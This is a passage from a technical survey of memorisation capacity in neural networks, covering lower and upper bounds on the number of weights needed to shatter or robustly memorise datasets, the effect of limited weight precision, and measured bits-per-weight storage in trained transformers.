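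Trained transformers show no sign of √n scaling in total size either. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) searched for the smallest one-layer transformer that could learn up to 49,920 random facts perfectly, tuning the training separately for each size. Storage levelled off at about 2 bits per weight, counting every weight including the vocabulary table, so the number of weights grew at least in proportion to the number of facts.

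## Datasets that need more weights, and datasets that need fewer

When the points may lie extremely close together, storing their positions takes so many bits that the √n constructions no longer save weights, and ReLU networks again need order n weights. The VC argument cannot show this because it uses only one shattered set. The proofs that do show it rely on the architecture shattering every allowed set.

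### Shattering every set

A network may fail to shatter a set only because the set is special. For example, a threshold unit cannot shatter three points on a line. *Remarks on Interpolation and Recognition Using Neural Nets* (1990) therefore proposed a measure of capacity that is less sensitive to such sets.

Sontag's *Shattering All Sets of K Points in 'General Position' Requires (k-1)/2 Parameters* (1997) proved that small networks also fail on sets that are not special in this way. For certain classes of analytic functions with W parameters, the samples of 2W + 2 points that the class cannot shatter include a nonempty open set, meaning that every point of a sample in that set can move slightly in any direction and the class still cannot shatter the sample. Some of these samples are therefore in general position, so shattering all sets of n points in general position takes at least (n −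 1)/2 parameters. According to Siegel, the bound also holds for ReLU networks. For a million points it is about 500,000 weights, while the explicit VC bound for fully connected networks is 354 weights.

The restriction to certain classes of functions is necessary because the one-weight sine classifier from the first section shatters almost every set of points on a line, however large. Suppose the only combination of the points with whole-number coefficients that equals zero is the one whose coefficients are all zero. Then the angles θx₁, …, θxₙ come arbitrarily close to every possible combination of angles as θ grows, so every sign pattern occurs.

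Sontag's theorem does not specify how close together the points of a failing sample have to be, so a dataset whose points are at least δ apart might never be a failing sample. The √n constructions show that it never is when 1/δ is at most polynomial in n.

### Points that are exponentially close

Siegel showed that there is a constant c such that, if δ < e^(−cn), a ReLU architecture needs at least n/6 weights to shatter every set of n points in the unit ball that are at least δ apart.

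The proof needs only points on a line, since these are allowed datasets in any dimension. Place T evenly spaced points between 0 and 1, with T even and at least 2n, and group them into T/2 neighbouring pairs. Choose any n/2 of the pairs, and require a positive output at the left point of each and a negative output at the right point. The chosen pairs contain n points at least 1/T apart, so for δ = 1/T the architecture must be able to satisfy this requirement for every choice of pairs. There are at least (T/4)^(n/2) / (n/2)! choices.

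One function can serve many choices, but only if its output falls from positive to negative inside every chosen pair. Its sign changes at most M = 3·(2w₁)(2w₂)⋯ times, by the bound from the first section, so it serves at most M^(n/2)/(n/2)! choices. Dividing one number by the other shows that the architecture must produce at least

(T/4M)^(n/2)

different sign patterns on the T points.

For example, when n = 4 and T = 8, there are four pairs and six ways to choose two of them. A function with at most three sign changes can change from positive to negative inside at most two pairs, so it works for at most one choice. The architecture must therefore be able to produce at least six sign patterns.

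Warren's lemma limits the number of patterns from above. For each of the T inputs and each of the 2ᵁ on-off combinations of the U hidden neurons, the totals of those neurons and the output are U + 1 polynomials of degree at most L in the weights. The signs of all these polynomials determine the sign pattern, so the number of patterns is at most

2·(2eL·T·2ᵁ(U + 1)/W)^W.

This upper bound grows with T as T^W, and the lower bound grows as T^(n/2). If T grows while the architecture stays fixed, the other factors become negligible, so W must be at least n/2, which recovers Sontag's bound for ReLU networks. Siegel gets the smaller constant 1/6 by stopping at a finite T. The logarithms of the other factors are at most proportional to W, so once T exceeds e^(cn) they cannot compensate for a W below n/6.

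The layer-by-layer count gives the better bound on VC-dimension, but it would give a weaker result here. It counts the weights of early layers repeatedly, so the exponent of T would be S instead of W, and the argument would give a minimum of only order n/L.

For a specific network, one can solve the two inequalities for T. The network with one input, five hidden layers of ten neurons and 471 weights can change sign at most 9.6 million times. The table gives spacings at which it cannot shatter every set of n points.

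| Number of points n | Spacing δ |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2⁻³⁴ |
| 4,000 | 2⁻⁴⁹ |
| 2,000 | 2⁻⁹⁴ |
| 1,000 | 2⁻¹²⁷⁷ |

For this network, the layer-by-layer bound on the VC-dimension rules out only sets of more than about 23,400 points. Below 944 points, the proof gives no result, whatever the spacing of the points, because n/2 is then no larger than W.

No real dataset comes close to meeting the condition in Siegel's theorem. For a million points, e^(−n) is about 10^(−434,294), so two coordinates that far apart could agree in their first 434,000 decimal digits. For activation functions with polynomial pieces of higher degree, Siegel's proof needs an even smaller separation, below e^(−cn²), because the degree of the network's output grows exponentially with depth.

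Siegel also derives a limit on how well ReLU networks approximate functions. For many classes of functions on d variables with s derivatives, very deep networks achieve an error of order W^(−2s/d), which has twice the classical exponent. The class of functions whose derivatives of order d have a bounded integral is an exception. A bump in this class can be arbitrarily narrow, because narrowing it increases the derivative by the same factor as it reduces the volume, leaving the integral unchanged. One can therefore place n bumps of height about 1/n at points that the network cannot shatter, and choose a pattern of upward and downward bumps that it cannot match. The network then has the wrong sign on at least one bump, so its error is at least of order 1/n. Since n can be as small as about 6W, the error is at least of order 1/W, while the formula for the other classes would give 1/W².

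### Real-valued labels

Memorising n inputs with arbitrary real labels takes order n weights, however far apart the inputs are. Yang and Yang prove this by comparing dimensions. For n fixed inputs, each setting of the weights gives a list of n outputs, which is a point in n-dimensional space.

As the weight of a one-weight network varies, its outputs on two fixed inputs trace a curve in the plane. The curve can pass through all four quadrants, in which case the network produces all four sign patterns. But the curve cannot fill a square, so the network misses most pairs of real labels.

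In general, a network's outputs on n inputs are continuous, piecewise polynomial functions of its W weights. On any bounded region of weight space, these functions change at a bounded rate, so they cannot raise the dimension of a set. The possible lists of outputs therefore form a set of dimension at most W. If the network can fit every list of n labels between a and b, this set contains an n-dimensional cube, so W ≥ n. Continuity alone would not be enough for this argument, because some continuous curves fill a square.

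This argument works for any single set of n distinct points, including evenly spaced ones.

An interval of labels is more than the proof needs, since infinitely many labels are enough. For C labels, the layer-by-layer count in Yang and Yang's paper gives

Cⁿ ≤ C^W·(4en)^S

whenever W is at most n. Suppose the labels are whole numbers without an upper limit. Then C can grow while n and the architecture stay fixed, the factor (4en)^S becomes negligible, and W must be at least n.

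### How the minimum grows as points get closer

Yang and Yang also prove a lower bound that covers every separation δ and every number of classes C. A fully connected network of width w and depth L that memorises every allowed dataset satisfies

w²L ≳ min{n, log(1/δ) + √(n log C)},

where ≳ means "at least a constant times". When the input has few coordinates, w²L is of the same order as W. For a million points with binary labels, ignoring constants, the right-hand side is about 1,000 at δ = 10⁻⁶, about 2,000 at δ = e^(−1,000) and about 101,000 at δ = e^(−100,000). It reaches a million at about δ = e^(−1,000,000), where Siegel's result takes over. Between these extremes the best constructions use more weights than the bound requires.

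The proof extends Siegel's grid to C labels. In each chosen pair, the left point gets any label from the lower half of the range and the right point any label from the upper half. The logarithm of the number of sign patterns is then at least of order

n·(log C + [log(1/δ) − L log(w + 1)]₊),

where the subscript + replaces a negative number with zero. The subtracted term, L log(w + 1), is the logarithm of the largest number of straight pieces the output can have. Siegel's use of Warren's lemma gives an upper bound of order

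w²L·(log(1/δ) + wL + log C),

in which wL is the number of hidden neurons.

If wL is smaller than the expression in round brackets in the lower bound, the two brackets are of the same order and cancel, leaving w²L ≳ n. If wL is larger, it dominates the upper bound, so w²L·wL ≳ n log C. Since wL is at most w²L, this gives w²L ≳ √(n log C). In this case log(1/δ) is also less than 2wL, which accounts for the other term in the bound.

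In the same paper, Yang and Yang also obtain w²L² ≳ n when log(1/δ) is at least of order √n. This removes the logarithm from the VC bound on w²L², which is of order n/log n for binary labels. A network of constant depth and width of order √n reaches the new bound.

### Memorising a ball around each point

Memorisation so far has concerned only the n points themselves, so the network may give a different answer a tiny distance away. Robust memorisation requires the right label everywhere within a given radius of each point, so that small changes to an image, for example, do not change the answer. The balls of this radius around two points with different labels must not overlap, so the radius must be less than half the smallest distance between two such points. The robustness ratio ρ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the radius divided by this half-distance. Only the ratio matters, because rescaling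 the data changes nothing except the weights of the first layer.

Robustness raises the minimum width as well as the minimum number of weights. Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025), in *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization*, consider networks narrower than the input dimension d. If

ρ > 4832·n^(−2/w),

some dataset of n points defeats every network of width w, no matter how deep it is. To keep ρ fixed while n grows, the width therefore has to grow at least in proportion to log n. The networks of Vardi and colleagues have a constant width of 12, so the balls they tolerate must shrink as the dataset grows. The constant in the theorem is so large, however, that for width 12 it excludes nothing until n exceeds about 10²².

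In the other direction, Egosi and colleagues construct a network of width w, with w between 7 and d + 5, for every dataset with

ρ ≤ 0.15·n^(−2/(w − 6))/√d.

For a million points in 100 dimensions, this allows a ratio of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ at width 7, 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ at width 12 and 0.004 at width 26. The depth is of order nw log w, so the network has at least order n weights.

The exponent 2/(w − 6) comes from projecting the data. Vardi and colleagues project onto a line, which may shorten some distance by a factor of about n². A projection onto k dimensions shrinks a given distance by a factor s with probability of order s^(−k), so the worst factor over all pairs falls to about n^(2/k). The balls do not shrink in the projection but must still fit into the shortened gaps. The network uses six neurons in each layer for other purposes, which leaves k = w − 6.

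For larger ratios, a logarithmic width is far too small. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) prove in *The Cost of Robustness* that for some dataset the first hidden layer needs at least ρ²·min{n − 1, d} neurons. When n = d + 1, this dataset consists of the origin, which has one label, and the d points at distance 1 along the coordinate axes, which have the other label.

Suppose the first hidden layer has m neurons. If the difference between two inputs gives zero in all m weighted sums, the network gives the same output for both. These differences form a linear subspace of dimension at least d − m. The half-distance is ½, so the radius is ρ/2, and a point near the origin can differ from a point near an axis point by any vector within ρ of that axis point. The network must give different outputs for two such points, so every axis point must lie at least ρ from the subspace. The squared distances from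 the d axis points to the subspace add up to at most m, so at least one of them is at most m/d. Therefore ρ² ≤ m/d, or m ≥ ρ²d.

For three inputs and a single first-layer neuron with weights 1, 1 and −1, the subspace is a plane at distance 1/√3 (about 0.58) from each of the three axis points. No other weights put the plane further from all three, so one neuron is not enough for a ratio above 1/√3.

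A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels gives a network 3,072 inputs. With more images than inputs, the worst dataset at a ratio of 0.5 needs at least 768 neurons in the first layer. If that layer is fully connected, it needs about 2.4 million weights, counting those that are zero.

Kim and colleagues combine the width requirement with a VC argument, which shows that a network that robustly memorises n points also shatters more than n points. Let k be the largest whole number no greater than 1/(1 − ρ²), and suppose that k is at most d. The points to shatter are the k axis points e₁, …, e_k. Each labelling of them gives two data points. The first has coordinate 1 in the position of each positive axis point, −1 in the position of each negative one, and 0 in every position after the first k. The second is the first with all signs reversed.

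For k = 3 and the labels +, −, +, the data points are (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, −1). They are 2√3 apart, so the ratio of 0.816 that gives k = 3 makes the radius √2. The axis points (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are √2 from the first data point, and (0, 1, 0) is √2 from the second. Each axis point therefore lies on the edge of the ball with its own label. Because the output is continuous, the two balls fix the labels of all three axis points.

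With n/2 such pairs placed far apart, the network shatters about kn/2 points. Its VC-dimension is at most of order W², so W must be at least of order √(n/(1 − ρ²)). For ρ = 0.95 and at least 11 inputs, k is 10, and the network shatters about 5n points. The bound stops growing when k reaches d, where it becomes √(nd).

The two arguments together give

W = Ω((ρ²·min{n, d} + 1)·d + min{1/√(1 − ρ²), √d}·√n).

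For a million points, ignoring constants, the bound grows with the ratio as follows.

| Ratio ρ | 10 inputs | 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,010 | 2,100 |
| 0.5 | 1,190 | 252,000 |
| 0.9 | 2,385 | 813,000 |
| 0.99 | 3,270 | 988,000 |

With 10 inputs, almost all of the increase comes from the VC argument, and with 1,000 inputs, it comes from the width of the first layer. The width term starts to matter when ρ is above roughly 1/√d.

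Kim and colleagues show that Õ(√n) weights, plus those needed to read the input, still suffice when the balls are very small, with ρ at most 1/(5n√d). Their network projects the data onto about log n dimensions, cuts that space into cells so that each ball lies inside one cell, and numbers the cells. It then uses the method of Vardi and colleagues to memorise the label for each number. For a million points in 100 dimensions, however, this limit on ρ is only 2 × 10⁻⁸. For ρ above 1/(5√d), their networks have Õ(nd²ρ⁴) weights and a width of about ρ²d, which matches the width requirement up to logarithmic factors when n > d.

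Yu, Gao and Zhang (2024), in *Optimal Robust Memorization with ReLU Neural Networks*, had already studied balls of almost the largest possible radius, measuring distance by the largest difference in any one coordinate. They proved that a network needs a width of at least d to handle every radius below the limit. Their network has width 3d + 1, depth 2n + 1 and (n − 1)(12d + 5) + 2 nonzero weights. For each data point, it computes a function that equals the point's label inside its ball and falls steeply outside, and it returns the largest of these values. For a million points in 100 dimensions, this takes about 1.2 billion weights, roughly 400 times as many as a network that joins the projected points with straight segments.

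### Datasets that need fewer weights

All these lower bounds concern an architecture that must handle every allowed dataset and every labelling. A particular dataset may need far fewer weights. In practice people choose the architecture after seeing the data. *Memorization With Neural Nets* (Dirksen, Finke and Genzel, 2024) bounds the size of a network for one given dataset with two classes. The bound depends on the geometry of the classes, and n does not appear in it.

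The geometric measure is the number of balls needed to cover each class. A ball may be large if it lies far from the other class but has to be small near the boundary between them. Let M₋ and M₊ be the numbers of balls for the two classes, and suppose that all points lie in the unit ball and that the centres of the two coverings are at least δ apart. For networks of step-function neurons, the number of weights is then of order

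(d + M₋)·(log(2M₋M₊)/δ + ω),

where ω measures the size of the pieces of data inside the balls. If the data lie in a k-dimensional subspace, ω is at most of order k/δ.

Dirksen and colleagues give a randomised algorithm that builds the network:

1. It draws random hyperplanes until at least one of them separates each negative point from each positive point, with the positive point on the side where the neuron is on. Each hyperplane becomes a neuron in the first layer.
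2. It picks a negative point and looks at the first-layer neurons that are off there. Every positive point switches on at least one of these. A second-layer neuron counts how many of them are on and fires only if the count is lower than at every positive point. It fires at the chosen point and usually at its negative neighbours too.
3. It repeats the second step for negative points that no second-layer neuron covers yet, until none are left. The network answers "negative" when any second-layer neuron fires.

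With many random hyperplanes spread over a wide range, the region where a second-layer neuron fires approaches a ball around the chosen point that extends to the nearest positive point. This is why the number of covering balls limits the size of the second layer. The formula is directly proportional to the number of balls covering the negative class, while M₊ appears only inside a logarithm, so it is better to treat the simpler class as the negative one.

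For data in a 5-dimensional subspace of a 100-dimensional space, with M₋ = 10, M₊ = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives about 16,000 weights, ignoring constants, whether the dataset has a million points or a billion. For an architecture of step-function neurons that must memorise every labelling of a billion points, the lower bound of order n/log n is about 33 million weights. The formula also applies to infinite sets. For example, a finite number of balls can cover a disc and a ring around it, with a gap between them, so one finite network labels every point of both correctly.

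The saving depends on how the labels are arranged. On any fixed set of n points, a ReLU architecture with far fewer than √n weights can produce only a tiny fraction of the 2ⁿ labellings. Labels chosen uniformly at random therefore almost always need at least order √n weights, however regular the points are. Random labels also increase the number of balls in the covering, because neighbouring points often have different labels and each then needs its own small ball. M₋ can then be close to n/2, and the algorithm produces about n neurons, although step-function networks with order √n neurons can memorise well-separated data. Dirksen and colleagues show that this linear growth is a property of the algorithm, so a better proof would not remove it.

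## Bits per weight: limited precision and trained networks

A ReLU network can memorise n separated points with about √n weights only because some of those weights have about √n bits. For a million points in 100 dimensions, the network of Vardi and colleagues packs 224 positions of 54 bits each into a single 12,096-bit integer. Computers usually store a weight in 8, 16 or 32 bits. If the number of bits per weight is fixed, the minimum number of weights grows in proportion to n, or very nearly so.

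### Counting networks instead of sign patterns

Take an architecture with fixed wiring and W weights of B bits each. Together the weights form a string of WB bits, so they have at most 2^(WB) settings, and each setting determines one function. Shattering n points takes 2ⁿ different functions, one for each labelling. Hence n ≤ WB, or

W ≥ n/B.

A network with 16-bit weights needs at least 1,000,000/16 = 62,500 weights to memorise arbitrary binary labels for a million points, whereas the bound for real-valued weights is of order 1,000. For other precisions, the minimum is the number of points divided by the bits per weight.

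| Bits per weight | Fewest weights for a million binary labels |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 4 | 250,000 |
| 8 | 125,000 |
| 16 | 62,500 |
| 32 | 31,250 |
| 64 | 15,625 |

*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) notes that some large language models use only the weights −1, 0 and 1. Each weight then holds at most log₂3 ≈ 1.58 bits, so a million binary labels need at least about 631,000 weights. More classes also raise the minimum, because the labels of n points with C classes carry n·log₂C bits. With 1,000 classes and 16-bit weights, a million points need at least about 623,000 weights.

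A fixed architecture with W weights of B bits each can compute at most 2^(WB) functions, so its VC-dimension is at most WB, whatever its activation function. The one-weight sine classifier has infinite VC-dimension when its weight is a real number, but with a 16-bit weight it can compute only 65,536 functions and so shatters at most 16 points. For transformers with softmax attention, the best known bound for real weights grows with input length, while the WB bound holds at every length.

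If the wiring may depend on the labels, the position of each connection adds 2·log₂U bits to the B bits of its weight, as in the earlier count by Vardi and colleagues. The network therefore takes at most W(B + 2·log₂U) bits. Since U is at most W, there are at most 2^O(WB + W log W) networks, and their VC-dimension is O(WB + W log W). With 16-bit weights, memorising a million binary labels takes at least about 22,300 connections, each with up to 29 bits for its position and 16 for its weight. In general, memorising n labels takes at least on the order of n/(B + log n) connections, which is linear in n except for the logarithm.

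For the ten-layer network with 91,001 weights, the limit WB is about 1.46 million points at 16 bits per weight and 2.9 million at 32 bits. The layer-by-layer count, which allows real-valued weights, gives a limit of 10.6 million. WB is therefore the tighter limit for this network up to about 116 bits per weight.

### Fewer but longer weights

A network that memorises n points with far fewer than n weights needs more bits per weight. By the counting argument, a network with n^(1−ε) weights, where ε is between 0 and ½, needs on the order of n^ε bits in each. For a million points, that is about 100 bits per weight with 10,000 weights, and 1,000 bits per weight with 1,000 weights. The Goldberg–Jerrum bound shows that a ReLU network with fewer than order √n weights cannot memorise the points at any precision.

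Vardi and colleagues construct networks that achieve this trade-off up to logarithmic factors. As in their method for limiting depth, they split the points into groups, here n/B² groups of B² points, and use a narrow subnetwork for each group. Here the subnetworks run one after another instead of side by side, and each adds its output to a running total. Each subnetwork has about B weights of about B bits, so the whole network has about (n/B²)·B = n/B weights. For a million points and B = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms, there are 100 groups of 10,000 points and 10,000 weights in total.

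The logarithmic factors matter at the precision of real hardware. In this construction, one weight must hold at least one complete position, which takes 54 bits in the example with a million points in 100 dimensions. The theorem therefore does not give a network with 16-bit or 32-bit weights for that dataset.

For one chosen set of points, the digit-reading network of Bartlett and colleagues comes close to the limit of n/B weights. If it stores 16 labels in each number, it shatters a million points with 62,500 stored numbers and 514 other weights, in 83 layers. The largest of these other weights are about 2¹⁸, so a few need slightly more than 16 bits when written as whole numbers.

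A network also needs depth to make use of weights with many bits. Kim and colleagues prove that one can round each weight of any depth-L network to Õ(L) bits while changing the output by at most a chosen error ν on a bounded domain. The Õ hides powers of the logarithms of the width, the largest weight, the size of the domain and 1/ν. When B is of order L, the limit WB is of order WL, which agrees with the layer-by-layer bound up to logarithms. A ten-layer network whose weights are moderate in magnitude therefore gains little from storing them to thousands of digits.

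With some activation functions other than ReLU, a network with a fixed number of neurons can reach any desired accuracy if its weights have enough digits. *Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity* (2026) encodes the whole target function in a single integer, which grows as the permitted error ε shrinks. For functions of d variables with smoothness α, counting distinct networks shows that some target needs at least on the order of ε^(−d/α) bits. With two variables, α = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is about 10,000 bits, ignoring constants.

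### Random data as a test of storage

A trained network may store much less than the limit of WB bits. Researchers usually measure how much it stores by training it on random labels or random strings. Such data has no pattern to learn, so any accuracy better than guessing must come from information in the weights.

Chiyuan Zhang and co-authors made random labels a standard test of memorisation in 2017. They gave the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 random labels from ten classes, and an image classifier with about 1.6 million weights fitted all of them. The labels carry about 166,000 bits, or 0.1 bits per weight, so the dataset was too small to reveal the network's limit. *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* (2024) concluded that the number of samples a network can fit depends on the data and nearly every part of the training routine, as well as the number of weights. Networks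 often fitted fewer samples than their number of weights would allow.

Random data can stand in for the worst case in a counting argument. If each of n keys may have any of V values, there are Vⁿ possible tables of facts. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this count to show that storing every table takes on the order of n·log V weights when each weight has a constant number of bits. There are too many tables to test them all, so the experiments in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) search for the smallest network that stores randomly drawn one-to-one tables. Using random tables barely weakens the bound, because an architecture with W weights of B bits each that can store only half of all Vⁿ tables still needs WB ≥ n·log₂V − 1.

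Garcia and colleagues also give a formula that computes the weights of a fact-storing network without training. The resulting network stores on the order of W/log W facts with W weights, which is the best possible order at constant precision. An earlier formula needed 10 to 104 times as many weights to store the same number of facts.

### Measurements on transformers

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained GPT-2-style transformers with 1 million to 500 million weights on invented biographies of 10,000 to 10 million people. Each biography contains about 47.6 random bits apart from the name, such as birth date, university and employer. The capacity ratio is the number of these bits the model has learned, calculated from its prediction error on the names and facts, divided by the number of weights. It peaked at about 2 bits per weight and never exceeded 2.3, provided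 the model had seen every fact 1,000 times. LLaMA and Mistral architectures also came close to 2, as did GPT-2 without its feed-forward layers.

Rounding the trained weights from 16 bits to 8 left the capacity unchanged, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per weight.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) uses random strings in place of facts. Each string has 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contains 11 bits per token, or 704 bits in total. A compression program that uses a model's predictions needs −log₂p bits to encode a string that the model gives probability p. If a trained model gives one of its training strings a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the program needs 100 bits, and the model has stored the other 604. Unlike a test of perfect recall, this measure counts partly memorised strings.

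They trained GPT-2-style models with 100,000 to 20 million weights for a million steps each. As the dataset grew, the total number of stored bits rose and then levelled off. They took the highest total over all dataset sizes as the model's capacity, which came to between 3.5 and 3.6 bits per weight. In a separate comparison on 16 model shapes, the average was 3.51 with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so the extra 16 bits of precision added about 0.3 bits of storage per weight.

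Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated this measurement on a transformer with 2.2 million weights and found 3.95 bits per weight. They mainly studied LoRA adapters, small sets of new weights trained on top of a frozen model, which stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable weight. Adapters with about 37,000 weights stored 3.06 bits per weight on the feed-forward layers and 2.03 on the attention layers, so a weight's position in the network affects how much it stores.

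Two smaller experiments used tables of random labels. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) reports that a two-layer transformer learned 80% of a table that assigned a random number from 1 to 512 to each pair of numbers in that range, or 2.9 bits per weight. When training changed only the vectors that represent the tokens, the figure fell to 0.4 bits per trainable weight. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) reports about 0.785 bits per weight for two-layer transformers trained on random labels.

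The table compares the measurements at known precision with the ceiling of B bits per weight.

| Source | Data | Precision | Bits stored per weight | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | random strings | 32 bits | 3.83 | 12% |
| Morris and colleagues | random strings | 16 bits | 3.51 | 22% |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | invented biographies | 8 bits, after training | about 2 | 25% |
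| Allen-Zhu and Li | invented biographies | 4 bits, after training | 0.7 | 18% |

At these rates, memorising a million random binary labels would take about 286,000 weights at 3.5 bits each, 500,000 at 2 bits, and 1.3 million at Song and Ye's 0.785. The counting bound for 16-bit weights is 62,500 weights.

### Storage grows in proportion to the number of weights

Stored bits grow roughly linearly with W in all the studies that varied model size. Allen-Zhu and Li found about 2 bits per weight across a 500-fold range of sizes. Song and Ye fitted a straight line with an intercept of 625 bits, which is negligible for all but the smallest models.

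In the experiments of Basareh and colleagues, storage levelled off at about 2 bits per weight, as mentioned earlier, so the total number of weights then grew linearly with the number of facts. The number of weights outside the vocabulary table grew only like (log N)², because the smallest width at which their one-layer transformer memorised N random facts grew like log N. At 49,920 facts there were only 4,617 such weights, which could hold at most 148,000 bits even at 32 bits each. The facts carry about 700,000 bits in total, since each names one of 16,640 entities. Most of the information must therefore be in the vocabulary table, which has a row for every entity and made up 99% of all weights.

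The measurements do not show the increase in bits per weight with depth that would be expected if trained networks used their weights as the √n constructions do. For 32-bit models of width 256, Morris and colleagues report 3.12 bits per weight with one layer, 4.01 with two, 3.68 with four and 3.96 with eight. Basareh and colleagues kept the width at 8 and found that the number of memorised facts grew more slowly than the number of layers L, roughly as L^0.65 or log L. However, training became less stable with depth, and most of the deeper models needed more than three quarters of the permitted training time.

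With 16-bit weights, counting alone rules out anything much better than linear growth, so these experiments could never have found √n scaling. Their linear growth is therefore consistent with the √n theorems. But limited precision does not explain the measured rate, because doubling the precision raised storage only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

### When training fails to fit

A network that fits random data must have suitable weights, but one that fails to fit may either have none or have been trained in a way that missed them. Gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find the best weights, so Morris and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds on capacity.

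In several experiments, training clearly caused the low storage. Tan and colleagues attached an adapter to a frozen network with random weights, and the adapter stored only 0.71 bits per weight. The frozen output layer had such a small scale that no token could get a probability above about 2%. Multiplying the outputs by a single trainable number raised storage to 3.23 bits per weight, more than the same adapter stored on a pretrained network.

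*Linger and Lose* (2026) trained GPT-2-style models from scratch at several precisions and compared their capacity with that of identical 16-bit models. Models with 8-bit weights kept more than 90% of the 16-bit capacity. Models with three-valued weights kept 36% at 2.5 million weights and 6% at 50 million. The number of facts grew with the model, so a limit due to precision would have reduced capacity by the same share at every size. The larger three-valued models learned many of the facts, then lost most of them before training ended.

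Training settings can change the apparent scaling law. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and the batch size, the number of weights outside the vocabulary table grew like N^1.5. When they tuned more settings, it grew like (log N)² on the same data and architecture.

An experiment can also underestimate a network's capacity if it stops training too early. The full-model figure of Tan and colleagues rose from 3.04 bits per weight after 16,000 steps to 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. Allen-Zhu and Li measured about 1 bit per weight instead of 2 when the model saw each fact only 100 times. Song and Ye found that the time to memorise a dataset grew exponentially with the share of the model's estimated capacity that the dataset filled. Their fitted formula gives about 37 passes through the data when the dataset fills 10% of that capacity and about 3,100 when it fills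 50%.

Successful runs do not establish the VC-dimension either. A run with random labels tests only one of the 2ⁿ labellings of one set of n inputs, while shattering that set requires fitting all of them. By Cover's formula, a threshold unit with W weights can produce exactly half of all labellings of 2W points in general position. It would therefore fit random labels on 2W such points about half the time, although it shatters no set of more than W points. For a single unit, tests with random labels thus suggest a capacity of 2 bits per weight, twice the VC-dimension.

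## Where the upper and lower bounds still differ

For weights of unlimited precision, the lower bounds from counting proofs nearly match the upper bounds from constructions on how large a ReLU network must be to memorise a dataset. The bounds still differ by logarithmic factors in several cases, and by a power of n for networks of limited depth on points that lie extremely close together.

### The VC-dimension at a given depth

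The largest VC-dimension of a ReLU network with W weights and L layers is at least of order WL log(W/L), by bit extraction, and at most of order WL log W, by the layer-by-layer count. Ignoring constant factors, the bounds differ by a factor of log W / log(W/L), which is at most 100 when L is at most W^0.99. Bartlett and colleagues expect every practical network to fall in that range.

In extremely deep networks, the older bound O(W²) is the smaller upper bound. It equals WL·(W/L), so it has the same order as the lower bound when L is proportional to W. The best upper bound at any depth is therefore of order WL·min{log W, W/L}. The gap is widest where the two upper bounds cross, at W/L = log W, and the ratio of the upper to the lower bound there is log W / log log W. A network with a million weights reaches this point at about 50,000 layers, where the ratio is 4.6.

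In a fully connected network with layers of equal width, W is about w²L and U is about wL, so W/L is about w². Substituting these into the three bounds gives:

- WL log(W/L) becomes order w²L² log w.
- WL log W becomes order w²L² log(wL).
- WU becomes order w³L².

The VC-dimension therefore lies between order w²L² log w and order min{w²L² log(wL), w³L²}. The ratio of the upper bound to the lower is min{log(wL), w} / log w, which stays bounded if the width w is constant or the depth L is at most a fixed power of w. In the second case, this is because log(wL) is at most a multiple of log w. The bounds differ by more than a constant factor only when the width grows and the depth grows faster than any power of the width. For a given depth, the ratio is largest at a width of about log L, where it is of order log L / log log L. The table shows the ratio for two depths, with base-2 logarithms and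 no constants.

| Width w | Ratio at 1,000 layers | Ratio at 1,000,000 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 16 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 24 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

A ratio of 10 would require about 9 × 10¹⁵ layers. The constants these orders omit matter more at realistic sizes, as the 190-fold gap for the earlier digit-reading network shows.

### Where the counting proof loses the factor

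The bounds can be compared by how many bits each weight contributes per layer. In layer i of an equal-width network, the layer-by-layer count applies Warren's lemma to about mw polynomials of degree i in about iw² weights. The number of pieces grows by a factor of at most about (2em/w)^(iw²), so each weight adds at most about log₂(m/w) bits. For m of order w²L², that is roughly log₂w + 2·log₂L bits per layer. Bit extraction reads only order log₂w digits per layer from each stored number. The bound of order WU allows each weight one bit per neuron, or w bits per layer.

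The upper bound has an extra log L because its proof applies the lemma separately in each layer and assumes the maximum split of weight space each time. A proof that most parts of weight space split less often could remove this factor. Raising the lower bound by shattering a larger set would require another way of storing labels, because the mod-2 limit rules out better bit extraction.

Neither bound had improved by late 2026. In June, Yang and colleagues still cited the lower bound of order WL log(W/L) as the standard result, and in October Nagler identified very deep networks of slowly growing width as the range where the upper and lower VC-dimension bounds diverge.

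### What bounded weights settle

The gap matters for approximation. Networks that approximate every function with d variables and smoothness s also shatter a grid of bumps, as described earlier, so an upper bound on the VC-dimension limits their accuracy. With unlimited weights, this argument shows that the worst-case error is at least of order

min{w²L² log(wL), w³L²}^(−s/d).

Nagler constructs networks with an error of order (w²L² log w)^(−s/d) at every width and depth. This upper bound matches the lower bound when the width is constant or the depth is at most a power of the width. In the remaining range, the best rate for unlimited weights is unknown, but the gap between the bounds is small. For s = 1, two variables and a million layers, they differ by a factor of at most about 2.3, ignoring constants.

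If the weights are bounded, a different measure of size gives the answer. The covering number of a family of functions is the smallest number of functions such that every member of the family lies within ε of one of them, and its logarithm is the metric entropy. Ou and Bölcskei (2024), in *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks*, determine the entropy of fully connected ReLU networks on the unit cube up to a constant factor. In this subsection, B is the largest allowed size of a weight, not its precision in bits. The entropy is then of order

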